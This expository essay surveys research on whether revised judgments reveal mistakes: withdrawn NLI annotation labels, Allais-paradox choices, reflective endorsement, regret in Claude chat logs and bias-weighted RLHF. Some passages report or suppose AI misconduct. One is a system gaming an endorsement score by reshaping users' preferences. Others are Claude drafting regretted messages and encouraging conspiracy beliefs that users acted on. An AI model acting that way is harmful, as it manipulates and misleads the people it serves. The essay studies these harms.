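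In the first round, each annotator gave every pair one or more labels, with a one-sentence reason for each label. This took about 26 hours per person and produced 1,933 reasons in total. In the second round, each annotator read all 1,933 reasons, without names attached, and answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to whether each reason made sense for its label.

Two annotators who call the same pair neutral give two reasons for one label, so the 1,933 reasons support only 878 different labels. Annotators later failed to endorse 221 of their own reasons, or 11%. For 129 of the 878 labels, or 14.7%, none of the annotators who gave the label endorsed their own reason for it, and these labels count as errors. They include 25% of the contradiction labels and 20% of the entailment labels, but only 6% of the neutral labels, which are cautious and easy to keep defending.

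One published pair is about newspaper preprints, which are advertising inserts printed in advance. The premise is that their price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5.

| Label | Reason | Does the author still accept it? | Others who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | It is $5 for a piece of newspaper (annotator 4) | No | 0 of 3 |
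| Neutral | The premise tells us how low the price may be, not how high (annotator 1) | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Neutral | The premise doesn't give a maximum (annotator 3) | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Contradiction | The premise says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 (annotator 2) | No | 2 of 3 |

Entailment and contradiction both count as errors here, and only neutral is still valid. No annotator defended entailment. Annotator 2 gave the contradiction label but later withdrew it. Two of the other three annotators accepted the reason for contradiction, so a majority vote would have kept that label.

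### Finding the withdrawn labels

The researchers then tested whether software could pick out the 129 errors. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious.

*Precision in the top 100* is the percentage of errors among the first 100 labels in the list. *Average precision* also depends on the order of the labels. For each error, it takes the percentage of errors among the labels from the top of the list down to that error, then averages these percentages. If a list of five labels has errors in first and fourth place, the percentages are 100 and 50, and the average precision is 75%. If the errors are in second and third place, the percentages are 50 and 67, and the average precision is about 58%. Both lists have two errors in the top four, but the first scores higher because one of its errors is at the top.

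GPT-4 read the premise, the hypothesis and all the annotators' reasons, and gave the probability that each reason made sense for its label. The researchers averaged these probabilities for each label and treated a low average as suspicious. They also built scores from people's judgments. The best of these counted how many times annotators had answered "yes" to someone else's reason for the label.

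| | Average precision | Precision in the top 100 | Average precision when combined with author counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 14.7 | 14.7 | |
| Datamaps | 22.8 | 23.7 | 50.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.6 | 21.0 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4 | 31.3 | 46.0 | 47.4 |
| Number of authors | 40.8 | 42.0 | 40.8 |
| Peers' "yes" answers, average per reason | 42.2 | 46.0 | 47.8 |
| Peers' "yes" answers, total | 46.5 | 47.0 | 47.8 |

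GPT-4's top 100 contained 46 errors, about three times as many as chance would produce. It had an advantage over Datamaps, which trains a small language model on the labels and flags those that are hard to learn as suspicious. GPT-4 was given the annotators' reasons and Datamaps wasn't, so this comparison doesn't show that GPT-4 understands the sentences better. But having the reasons isn't enough, because GPT-3.5 was given them too and did only slightly better than chance.

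The peers had also read the reasons. Their top 100 contained 47 errors, one more than GPT-4's, a difference that could easily be luck. But their average precision was 15 points higher, so they must have ranked errors higher within the top 100, ranked the remaining errors higher in the rest of the list, or both.

Much of this lead comes from the way the researchers defined an error, which requires everyone who gave a label to withdraw it. Suppose that annotators withdraw 11% of their reasons independently of one another. A label given by one person then has an 11% chance of being an error, while a label given by two has a chance of about 1%. Using only the number of people who gave each label yields an average precision of 40.8%. The peers' total reflects this number because a label with more reasons can collect more "yes" answers. GPT-4's score leaves it out by averaging over the reasons.

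The last column of the table removes this advantage by ranking labels by how many annotators gave them and using each method only to break ties. GPT-4 then reaches 47.4%, against 47.8% for the peers, so it judged the reasons about as usefully as three trained people did, at least for this purpose. Datamaps scores highest in this column, perhaps because what it measures overlaps less with what the annotators noticed.

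Even so, 54 of the 100 labels that GPT-4 rated most suspicious were false alarms, meaning that at least one of the annotators who chose them still accepted them. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that at most 11 of GPT-4's top 100 were the only valid label for their pair, and the same was true of every method based on human judgments. So at least 43 of GPT-4's 54 false alarms were legitimate readings of pairs that also had another valid label.

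The prompt may have contributed to this. The models had to judge whether each reason made sense, and an annotator can withdraw a reason that still makes sense to others. In the paper's sample exchange about the newspaper inserts, a GPT model gave the entailment reason a probability of 0, the two neutral reasons 0.9 and 0.8, and the contradiction reason 0.9. The last score matches the judgment of the two peers who accepted contradiction, but not that of the annotator who wrote the reason and later withdrew it.

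### Why annotators withdraw a label

Some of the withdrawn labels are clearly mistakes. For a pair about Jesuit missionaries in Asia, annotator 1 chose contradiction and gave a sensible reason, but also chose entailment because the premise and hypothesis "suggest that the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence mentions a speaker, and the reason reads as if it belonged to a different pair. All four annotators, including annotator 1, rejected it.

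Other withdrawals come from false beliefs. One premise says that students of human misery "can savor its underlying sadness", and the hypothesis says that they will be delighted to see how sad it is. Annotator 4 chose contradiction, arguing that to savor something means to understand it, not to enjoy it. In the second round, the annotator rejected this reason and accepted two other people's reasons for neutral.

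Annotator 1 first labeled the same pair neutral because it was unclear whether the students would be delighted, but later rejected that reason and accepted annotator 2's argument that savoring implies delight. The first answer is hard to call a mistake, since annotators 3 and 4 both accepted it. Annotator 1 may have reconsidered or may have been persuaded by annotator 2's argument.

An annotator can also come to doubt a reason but still accept the label. Annotator 2 called the Jesuit pair a contradiction because the missionaries did not try to expand their territory, and later marked this reason "I don't know". But annotator 2 accepted all three of the other annotators' reasons for contradiction, so they evidently did not doubt the label itself. The label did not count as an error because the other annotators who chose it stood by their reasons. It would have counted as one if only annotator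 2 had chosen it.

### Reflection or conformity

Annotators saw everyone else's reasons while rejudging their own, so they might have withdrawn a label after careful reflection or because they wanted to fit in. Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed the names to reduce group pressure. Annotators also worked in different weeks, could accept several conflicting labels, and didn't see one another's verdicts. But an annotator who saw three reasons for "neutral" and one for "contradiction" could still tell which label was more popular.

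Agreement between the annotators rose after the withdrawals, from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does and can handle more than two annotators. The rise could come from removing random slips or from annotators giving way to the majority. Annotator 1's change of mind about savoring counts against simple conformity, because Annotator 1 switched from a label two annotators had given to a label only one had given.

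*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the VariErr data to find out what predicts a withdrawal. Withdrawals depended a great deal on the annotator and very little on the sentence pair. In the paper's model, a typical annotator withdraws a reason about 7% of the time. An annotator one standard deviation more inclined to withdraw does so about 21% of the time, and an annotator one standard deviation less inclined does so about 2% of the time.

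The differences in how often annotators withdrew labels probably have more to do with how strict they were, with themselves as well as with others, than with how carefully they worked. If some annotators had simply made more mistakes, their colleagues should have rejected their reasons more often, and Chew and colleagues found almost no such effect. Whether someone accepted a reason depended much more on who was judging than on who had written it. In one published example, the annotators disagree about whose head a man called Tommy brings a picture down on. Annotator 3 accepted all five reasons for this pair and annotator 4 rejected all five. With only four annotators, one unusual person could account for much of the pattern.

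Chew and colleagues also compared ambiguous pairs with clear ones. On ambiguous pairs, the odds that an annotator's label differed from the consensus were nine times higher, but the odds that the annotator withdrew it were about a third lower. If people withdrew labels mainly to fit in, one would expect higher odds of withdrawal on ambiguous pairs, where they would meet the most opposition. However, the researchers used the annotations themselves to decide which pairs were ambiguous, so part of this result may follow from that definition.

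People also seem fairly confident when they disagree. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026), five annotators labeled each of 225 sentence pairs and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Their average confidence was 5.39 when all five agreed and 4.67 when they split three to two. Riedler and colleagues suggest that disagreement can reflect competing readings held with confidence. But the annotators gave these ratings when they labeled the pairs, and people can be confident about a label that they later withdraw.

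A direct test would show some annotators only their own reasons in the second round and show the rest everyone's reasons. If the second group withdrew more labels, the extra withdrawals would come from seeing other annotators' reasons. Some of those annotators might still be correcting mistakes rather than conforming. Annotator 4, for example, could have learned from the other reasons that "savor" means "enjoy".

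### How a reading differs from a preference

Two people can read a sentence differently without either being wrong, just as they can prefer different desserts. An observer who treats the less common reading or preference as an error will misjudge people. Most of GPT-4's false alarms were less common but valid readings that it flagged as errors.

But annotators have a known aim, to label each pair correctly. When annotator 4 disowns the label about savoring, we can call that label a mistake. With the woman who orders cake every night, we are still trying to find out what her aim is. Her regret at breakfast might mean that the cake was a mistake, or that she wants different things in the morning and the evening.

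Annotators also have no special authority over what a sentence means. Annotator 2 withdrew the contradiction label from the newspaper pair while two colleagues accepted it, and the colleagues might be right. If the woman says she never liked the cake, two friends who think she did have much weaker grounds for disagreeing. A person's word about what she values carries more weight than her word about the price of newspaper inserts, though it isn't final, especially since people also revise choices that have no correct answer.

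Annotators' readings also change with evidence. In Riedler and colleagues' experiment, five people judged hypotheses against captions of photographs, and later judged the same hypotheses against the photographs instead. The most common label changed for about half of the pairs, but overall disagreement did not clearly fall. It decreased for 63 pairs and increased for 85.

A model that can find withdrawn labels can therefore recognize slips and weak arguments when it is given the aim. This is probably the easier part of telling mistakes from preferences.

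### Models that check their own reasons

VariErr took the annotators more than 160 hours in total. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, Findings of ACL 2026) replaced the annotators in both rounds with language models. An earlier version (2025) describes experiments on the same 500 pairs with four open models, two Llama and two Qwen.

First, each model listed every distinct reason it could find for each of the three labels. The prompt allowed it to give none for an indefensible label, but the models almost always gave at least one. Three of them gave reasons for all three labels on every pair, while the human annotators had defended an average of 1.76 labels per pair. When a model defends every label, its reasons don't show which labels are valid, so the second step has to determine that.

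In that step, the model scored each reason from 0 to 1 according to whether it made sense for the label. Zuo and colleagues tried showing the model one reason at a time, all of its own reasons for the pair together, and all four models' reasons together (about 42 per pair).

| Average score | One reason at a time | With its own other reasons | With all four models' reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
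| Llama-70B | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Every model gave reasons lower scores when they were presented with rival reasons. Zuo and colleagues think that models are overconfident when given a reason in isolation, and that long lists may overwhelm smaller models. The change in task format might also lower the scores by itself, since the model returned one number for a single reason but had to score every reason in a list in one pass.

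The human annotators always saw the rival reasons, so there is no matching figure for people. If people respond as the models did, annotators would have kept some of the labels that VariErr counts as errors had they reread them without the rival reasons. It would still be unclear which verdict to trust, because people often notice that an argument is weak only after reading a better one.

The models' scores matched the annotators' withdrawals only weakly. Llama-70B got the best result when shown all four models' reasons, with an average precision of 26.8% and 31 errors in its top 100. Some of the smaller models did no better than chance. GPT-4 did better in the original study, but it scored the reasons the annotators had written. The models in EVADE scored model-generated reasons, and a model may generate a good reason for a label that an annotator chose for a bad reason. The model would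 then score the label as valid even though the annotator withdrew it.

### Better training without better agreement

Zuo and colleagues also tested whether removing suspected errors improves training. They took two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which had already learned the task from a large dataset, and trained them further on VariErr labels. The models then predicted how 100 crowd workers had split their answers on 550 other pairs from ChaosNLI.

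The researchers scored the predictions by F1, which measures how well the model gets the labels right (higher is better), and by KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted split of answers is from the real one (lower is better). The last row of the table gives the range over 12 versions, one for each combination of the four models and three ways of showing reasons.

| Training labels | BERT: F1 | BERT: KL | RoBERTa: F1 | RoBERTa: KL |
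|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels from the first round | 0.584 | 0.170 | 0.625 | 0.167 |
| Without those that annotators withdrew | 0.550 | 0.251 | 0.613 | 0.247 |
| Without those that a model flagged | 0.586 to 0.642 | 0.170 to 0.246 | 0.629 to 0.676 | 0.159 to 0.279 |

In all 24 comparisons, removing the labels that models flagged led to a higher F1 than removing those that annotators withdrew. It also led to a lower KL divergence in 23 of the 24. The abstract presents this as evidence that models could take over error detection from people. But on KL divergence, removing nothing was better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Removing the labels that annotators withdrew made the results worse on both measures.

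The annotators may still have been right to withdraw these labels. The test rewards a model for predicting a crowd's answers, including its mistakes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 35 of 100 crowd workers think the newspaper pair is a contradiction because they read it too quickly. A model that predicts the crowd well has to give contradiction a probability of about 35%. The researchers gave each label on a pair equal weight in training, so contradiction gets a third of the weight when all the first-round labels are included and none when the withdrawn labels are removed. Removing them brings the training data closer to what the annotators think on reflection, but further from what a crowd says at first.

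The strongest evidence that the test measures something else comes from the models' unchecked labels, which were meant only as a starting point. Before any checking, three of the four models gave reasons for every label on every pair, so each label had a weight of one third throughout and the data contained no information about any particular pair. Yet BERT reached a KL divergence of 0.118 after training on these data, better than the 0.170 it reached with the human labels, though its F1 fell to 0.450. Crowds often spread their answers widely, and KL divergence heavily penalizes a model that is too sure of one label.

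With all reasons in view, Llama-70B was good at approximating the crowd's answers but poor at finding the labels that annotators later withdrew. BERT had a KL divergence of 0.072 when trained on the labels that survived Llama-70B's check of its own reasons, compared with 0.071 when trained on the crowd workers' own answers. Llama-70B's scores from the same check had an average precision of only 26.8% at finding the withdrawn labels.

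The method also had an advantage over the annotators. It flagged a label if all of the label's reasons scored below a threshold, and Zuo and colleagues chose the thresholds partly by how closely the remaining labels matched the crowd's answers on the VariErr pairs. The test used different pairs, so this tuning was legitimate, but the annotators had no such target when they reread their reasons.

### Results from 2025 and what is missing

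*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement that also used VariErr. The organizers used only the first round of annotation. Entrants predicted how the four annotators' answers were divided in one task, and which labels each annotator had chosen in the other.

On the second task, a team called twinhter had the lowest error rate, 12.4%. The next two entries had error rates of 22.8% and 27.0%, compared with 34.5% for always giving the most common answer and 49.7% for guessing at random. Twinhter's system was based on BERT, a much smaller model than those behind the next two entries. It treated each combination of a text and an annotator as a separate training example so that it could learn individual annotators' habits. All three systems also used the annotators' written reasons. A reason often reveals the label,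 so the scores would be less impressive if the systems also had the reasons for the test pairs.

Another team, Uncertain (Mis)Takes, tied with twinhter for first place on the first task. It used a language model to write 128 reasons for each pair, grouped the reasons by whether they implied one another, and measured how varied the groups were. The team assumed that if a pair is ambiguous, the reasons for its different labels will not imply each other.

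None of these results show whether a system can recognize a mistake. To get a perfect score, a system would have to predict that annotator 4 will label the pair about savoring "contradiction", but the task would not reward it for knowing that annotator 4 will later withdraw that label.

Nobody seems to have published a test of the withdrawals themselves on models newer than those in EVADE, which all date from 2024. GPT-4 is older still, and a current model might well find more than 46 errors in its top 100. Its accuracy may still be limited, because withdrawals depend heavily on how strict each annotator is, which is hard to infer from the reasons. A system that learned each annotator's habits, as twinhter's did, might do better, and the second round of VariErr already contains 7,732 judgments it could learn from.

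## Choices that people revise when asked to reconsider

An annotator who withdraws a label has usually noticed something about the sentence, but someone who reconsiders a gamble has no text to check, because which gamble is better for her depends on what she wants. Changing her mind may still show that her first choice was a mistake by her own standard. Economists have looked for such mistakes among choices that break the rules of decision theory, and the Allais paradox is the best-known example.

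### The conflict in the Allais choices

Imagine that the prize depends on which of 100 numbered tickets a person draws. The two Allais choices then look like this:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, riskier option | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safer option | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
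| Second choice, riskier option | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

People who show the Allais pattern take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second, although the two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under both options. The statistician Leonard Savage held that a preference between two options should not depend on outcomes they share, which he called the sure-thing principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck begin their paper with Savage's 1954 remark that he had "corrected an error" in reversing one of his own preferences.

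The conflict with expected utility takes two lines of algebra. Let u(x) be the value of x million dollars to a person, with u(0) = 0. If she prefers the sure million, then

u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5).

If she prefers the riskier option in the second choice, then 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1). No values of u(1) and u(5) satisfy both.

Random slips are a poor explanation for the Allais pattern. The safer option's advantage is 0.11u(1) − 0.10u(5) in both choices, so under the noisy-choice formula she takes the safer option with the same probability q each time. The probability of the Allais pattern is q(1 − q), which is never more than 25%. The opposite pattern, riskier first and safer second, has the same probability. But in practice the Allais pattern is usually much more common than its opposite, so something systematic must be causing it.

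*The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* mentions two possible causes of these choices. If people perceive the probabilities imprecisely, their choices are mistakes. If they want to avoid regret, the choices express a true preference. Someone who turns down a certain million and then draws ticket 1 knows she gave up the million, while in the second choice she would probably have won nothing anyway.

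Suppose, with made-up numbers, that $1 million is worth 1 to her, $5 million is worth 1.5 and nothing is worth 0, except that winning nothing after refusing a sure million is worth −5. The riskier option in the first choice is then worth 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 1.5 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.99, slightly less than the sure million. In the second choice, the riskier option is worth 0.15 and the safer one 0.11. She maximizes expected utility both times and still shows the Allais pattern. Her choices conflict only if an analyst treats the two ways of winning nothing as the same outcome, which is a normative assumption.

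### Arguing with people about their choices

One way to find out whether people stand by the pattern is to explain the conflict and let them choose again. Slovic and Tversky did this in *Who accepts Savage's axiom?* (1974). As Nielsen and Rehbeck describe the study, participants answered questions based on the Allais paradox and on the Ellsberg paradox, a related puzzle about unknown probabilities. They then read arguments for and against their choices, and few revised them.

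That experiment was small and the money was imaginary. Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage’s axiom now?*, ran a new version with 147 people who had a financial incentive to choose what they really wanted. People again kept violating the sure-thing principle after hearing the argument for it.

By this test, most Allais choices look like preferences. But people can also stick to a choice because they didn't follow the argument or didn't like a researcher telling them they were wrong.

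### Asking people which rules they want to follow

Nielsen and Rehbeck got many more revisions with a different approach. They define a mistake as a rule violation that the person would not maintain after understanding what the rule and her choices imply. So they first had to find out which rules people wanted to follow.

Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first considered six standard rules of rational choice. One was transitivity: someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. The researchers drew the options as colored circles, so participants judged each rule without knowing which lotteries it would apply to. For each rule, participants could let the researchers use it to make a choice for them or make that choice themselves. Real prizes of up to $30 depended on this decision. On average, about 85% of participants adopted each rule.

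People might have adopted the rules to please the researchers or to save effort. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered a reversed version of each rule. Under reversed transitivity, for example, someone who chooses A over B and B over C gets C instead of A. Only about 11% adopted the reversed rules.

The researchers then gave participants 33 choices between lotteries, selected because people tend to break the rules when making them. People who had adopted a rule broke it no less often than those who had not. The rates were 30% and 24%, a difference that could be due to chance.

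Finally, participants saw each of their conflicts on a screen, with the rule beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or do neither. The wording was neutral, and the revised answers could also determine their pay. A later online experiment with 500 people tested only the independence rule, which requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when both are mixed with a third.

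| Rule that the choices broke | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Gave up the rule | Left both alone | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Six reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

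With the standard rules, people were more than three times as likely to change their choices as to give up the rule. With the reversed rules, they gave up the rule more often, so they weren't simply obeying whatever rule they were shown.

The Allais choices most directly break branch independence, the rule that replacing an outcome shared by both options with another shared outcome should not change which option a person prefers. Participants changed their choices in 12 of the 22 conflicts with this rule and never gave up the rule. This is very different from what Slovic and Tversky found, although 22 conflicts, all from a single question, are not much evidence.

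The procedure may explain the difference. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts Nielsen and Rehbeck's method, in which people endorse a rule in the abstract before they see the conflict, with Humphrey and Kruse's, which confronts people with the conflict directly. Nielsen and Rehbeck think that people who have endorsed a rule are in effect giving themselves advice, so they feel less pressure from the researcher. But endorsing a rule could also pressure people to be consistent with what they have just said.

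The online results are harder to reconcile with the idea that revisions reveal mistakes. People changed their choices to fit independence 31% of the time, and changed them to fit the opposite rule just as often. This is partly because people who adopted the opposite rule tended to have understood the instructions less well. But if confusion can lead people to revise toward a senseless rule, it probably also caused some of the revisions toward independence.

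The online participants also took a cognitive reflection test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. When people with below-average scores broke the independence rule, they changed their choices 36% of the time and gave up the rule 17% of the time. For people with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. Perhaps people with high scores make fewer careless choices, so more of their violations are deliberate. Or perhaps people with low scores are quicker to defer to a rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that the correlation doesn't show which explanation is right.

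### Labeling every violation a mistake

Going by what people did on reflection, a judge model that labeled every violation of these rules a mistake would be right in 47% of the 468 conflicts and wrong in the 13% where people gave up the rule. For independence, it would be right about a third of the time. These figures overstate the model's accuracy because they include only people who had said they wanted to follow the rule. Its kappa would be 0 however many people revised, because it gives every violation the same label.

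People changed nothing in the remaining 37% of conflicts, but the results for one rule suggest that these choices shouldn't simply be counted as preferences. First-order stochastic dominance requires people to choose one lottery over another if it gives at least as good a chance of beating any given amount of money. Anyone who wants money has no obvious reason to do the opposite. Participants adopted this rule 90% of the time, the highest rate of the six rules. Yet 85% of those who adopted it broke it at least once, and they changed nothing in 49% of these conflicts.

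Some participants may have left conflicts alone because they didn't understand the explanation, and others because they were tired. Across the rules, participants left 31% of conflicts alone the first time they faced a conflict with a given rule and 40% the last time, a difference that could be chance. In another version, people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, so they adopted more rules and faced more conflicts. The share they left alone rose from 33% to 65%, which is very unlikely to be chance. People who kept a choice late in the study may only have wanted to finish.

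Even when a conflict between two choices is a mistake, the conflict doesn't show which choice was wrong. Someone can resolve the conflict in her Allais choices by switching to the riskier option in the first or to the safer option in the second. $5 million is worth less than 1.1 times as much to her as $1 million if her first choice was right, and more than that if her second was. A helper managing her savings should be very cautious in the first case and can take more risk in the second.

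To be useful, a judge model would have to predict which choice a person would change, if any. Researchers could test this with records like Nielsen and Rehbeck's by giving the model the rule and the original choices, then having it predict whether the person changed a choice, gave up the rule or did nothing. Always predicting a changed choice would be right 47% of the time, so the model would need to do clearly better than that. It would also need to do well on the reversed rules, to show that it was predicting what people do rather than just applying decision theory.

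### Whether there is a rational preference to find

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden raise a more basic objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Economists who correct people's choices assume that anyone who reasoned properly would arrive at consistent preferences that don't depend on context. Infante et al. argue that this assumption has no good basis in psychology or philosophy, so people may have no such preferences to find.

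Imagine that the woman who likes cake eats at a cafeteria, where she takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. She may know everything relevant about both foods, make no error in reasoning, and simply want whatever catches her eye. Correcting her reasoning would then change nothing, because she would have no deeper desire that settles whether she really wants cake or fruit. An economist might still say that at least one of her choices is a mistake, since moving the plates doesn't change the food. A system built to infer her underlying preference would still produce one, but it would come from the system's assumptions.

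Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment gives this objection some support. In over a third of conflicts between a rule and their choices, participants kept both. Tiredness explains part of this, but Nielsen and Rehbeck also cite an argument by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that a person can reasonably hold a general rule and still want something else in a particular case.

Some behavioral welfare economists, who study how to judge people's well-being when their choices are unreliable, can avoid the objection by looking for misunderstandings instead of inconsistencies. If the woman takes the cake because she thinks it has no sugar, she is wrong about what she is choosing. To call this a mistake, they need facts about the cake and her beliefs, but no theory of what a rational version of her would want. But they find fewer mistakes this way. If someone reads the ticket table correctly and still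 makes the Allais choices, they have no grounds for calling those choices a mistake.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's work suggests a second reply. In their experiment, the participant adopts the rule herself and then decides whether to change her choices that break it, so Nielsen and Rehbeck don't have to assume that she had consistent preferences all along. They claim only that violations *can* be mistakes, and say that much more work would be needed to show when they are.

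This reply depends on trusting the later choice over the earlier one. Nielsen and Rehbeck trust it because people have strictly more information by then. People do, but the new information is about how their choices fit together, not about what it would be like to win or lose the money. Someone who switches after seeing the conflict may have discovered what she wanted, or she may have decided it on the spot. The difference may not matter much for a helper that acts on her behalf from then on, but it matters a great deal for a system that tries to work out what her earlier choices meant.

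### When and how one asks

If people's later views are to decide what counts as a mistake, someone has to decide how much later. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make this explicit in their definition of *reflective endorsement*, the degree to which a person still supports a course of events when she looks back on it. They require that

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

Here τ is what happened, and θ_T is the person's preferences at the time T when she looks back. D measures her dissatisfaction, which is high if, at T, she would rather have had some readily available alternative, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the system may cause. Kanwal and Tran call the definition "horizon-relative" because it depends on her preferences at T.

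The impatient woman from the first section shows how much T can matter. On Thursday evening she values the cake at 4 and the salad, whose benefit comes two days later, at about 3.3, so she endorses ordering the cake. By Saturday the pleasure of the cake is over and the salad's benefit would be worth the full 10, so she wishes she had ordered the salad. Her choice of cake therefore counts as a preference if T is Thursday but a mistake if T is Saturday, even though her reward function and impatience have not changed.

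Kanwal and Tran mention other versions of the definition, such as ones that require endorsement throughout a period or give distant regrets less weight. Someone still has to choose the period or the weights.

People's preferences may also change because of what they chose. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it and valued the rejected option less, mostly when they had no strong preference to begin with. A researcher who asks people about close decisions afterwards will therefore hear more approval than the decisions deserve.

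People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. They look more favorably on a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. They can also rank the same options differently depending on whether they are choosing between them, rating them or pricing them. The same person could easily give conflicting answers to "Was the cake a mistake?" and "Are you glad you had the cake?" on the same evening.

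An AI system that talks to people every day can influence θ_T itself. If its developers scored it on whether users later endorsed what it had done, it could improve its score by changing what they want. Kanwal and Tran therefore propose limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences from how they would have developed under some baseline. Their paper is theoretical and leaves open how to measure either this shift or a person's dissatisfaction. The shift is especially hard to measure because nobody can observe how the same person would have turned out without the system.

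### Regret in chat records

People sometimes say they regret something without being asked by a researcher. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such statements in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They were studying *disempowerment*, by which they mean that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

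A transcript rarely shows what a user values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each conversation none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three covered the potential for distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions. The other four covered circumstances that might make harm more likely, such as a user treating Claude as an authority. If the potential for harm was at least moderate, Opus also looked for signs that the harm had happened, including expressions of regret.

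To validate the ratings, a person labeled 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 labels. Opus gave the same label 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe", so the 96% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Sharma and colleagues don't correct either figure for chance. Since only one person did the labeling, we can't tell how often two people would have agreed.

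The researchers tested the classifiers that detect actual harm much less thoroughly. They adjusted the prompts until the outputs matched their own judgments on a handful of real examples. They argue that because such cases are so rare, a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't give an error rate. The classifier found actions that didn't fit the user's values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270. If it had wrongly flagged only one conversation in every 10,000, about 150 of those would be false alarms. A handful of examples is also too few to estimate how many real cases it missed.

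One summary covers about 50 conversations in which users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, typically to a partner, an ex or a relative. Many then expressed regret, in phrases like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". (To protect privacy, the phrases in these summaries are illustrative, not verbatim.) If the summary is accurate, this evidence would be hard to get in a laboratory, because the users were talking about their own actions, the stakes were real, and nobody had shown them a rule. "It wasn't me" is more informative than ordinary regret because the user is denying that the message expressed what they valued.

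However, many of these messages led to rejection, blocking or a worse quarrel, and people may have regretted the result more than the message. If two people send the same words and only one gets a warm reply, the other is much more likely to call the message a mistake. Similarly, someone who takes the riskier option in the first Allais choice and draws ticket 1 will surely wish she had taken the million, even if the gamble was right for her. Regret before the outcome is better evidence of a mistake, and some users apparently regretted their message the moment they sent it.

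Opus recognized regret that users had already expressed, which is much easier than predicting it. How users relate to Claude might help with prediction. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, signs of actual harm were more common when users treated Claude as an authority or were strongly attached to it. But the same model judged both the user's attitude and the harm from the same transcript, so regret at the end of a conversation could have influenced its other ratings.

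The absence of regret in a conversation is very weak evidence that the user has none. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they would miss a user who complained in a new one the next day, and many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never tell the chatbot. They found no cases in which users had actually made value judgments that weren't their own, but they warn against concluding that there were none.

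Some users had no regrets because they were still mistaken. Another summary describes about 50 cases in which users adopted false beliefs that Claude had encouraged, such as conspiracy theories, and often acted on them by ending relationships or confronting people. Most of these users kept their false beliefs. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with signs of this kind of harm had a higher rate of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall. A system that treated every action without later regret as a preference would classify these users' mistakes as preferences.

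## Training on feedback that a model judges biased

Chatbot developers rely partly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people's choices are biased, the chatbot can pick up the bias. Developers could ask annotators to reconsider each choice, but this would be slow and expensive. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) instead use a judge model to estimate how likely each choice is to reflect a bias, and they give suspicious choices less weight in training.

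A famous puzzle by Tversky and Kahneman illustrates the problem. Linda is bright and outspoken, and cared deeply about social justice as a student. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Most people pick the second, but every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the second cannot be more likely. Annotators who make this error would teach a chatbot to prefer the wrong answer.

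### Weighting each comparison

Developers usually give every comparison the same rationality parameter β in the noisy-choice formula. Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own. The judge estimates D, the probability that bias influenced the annotator's choice, and then

β = logistic(k(θ − D)).

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is 0.5, and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises past θ. If k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a choice with a D of 0.8 gets a β of logistic(−3), or 0.047, and a choice with a D of 0.2 gets a β of logistic(3), or 0.953.

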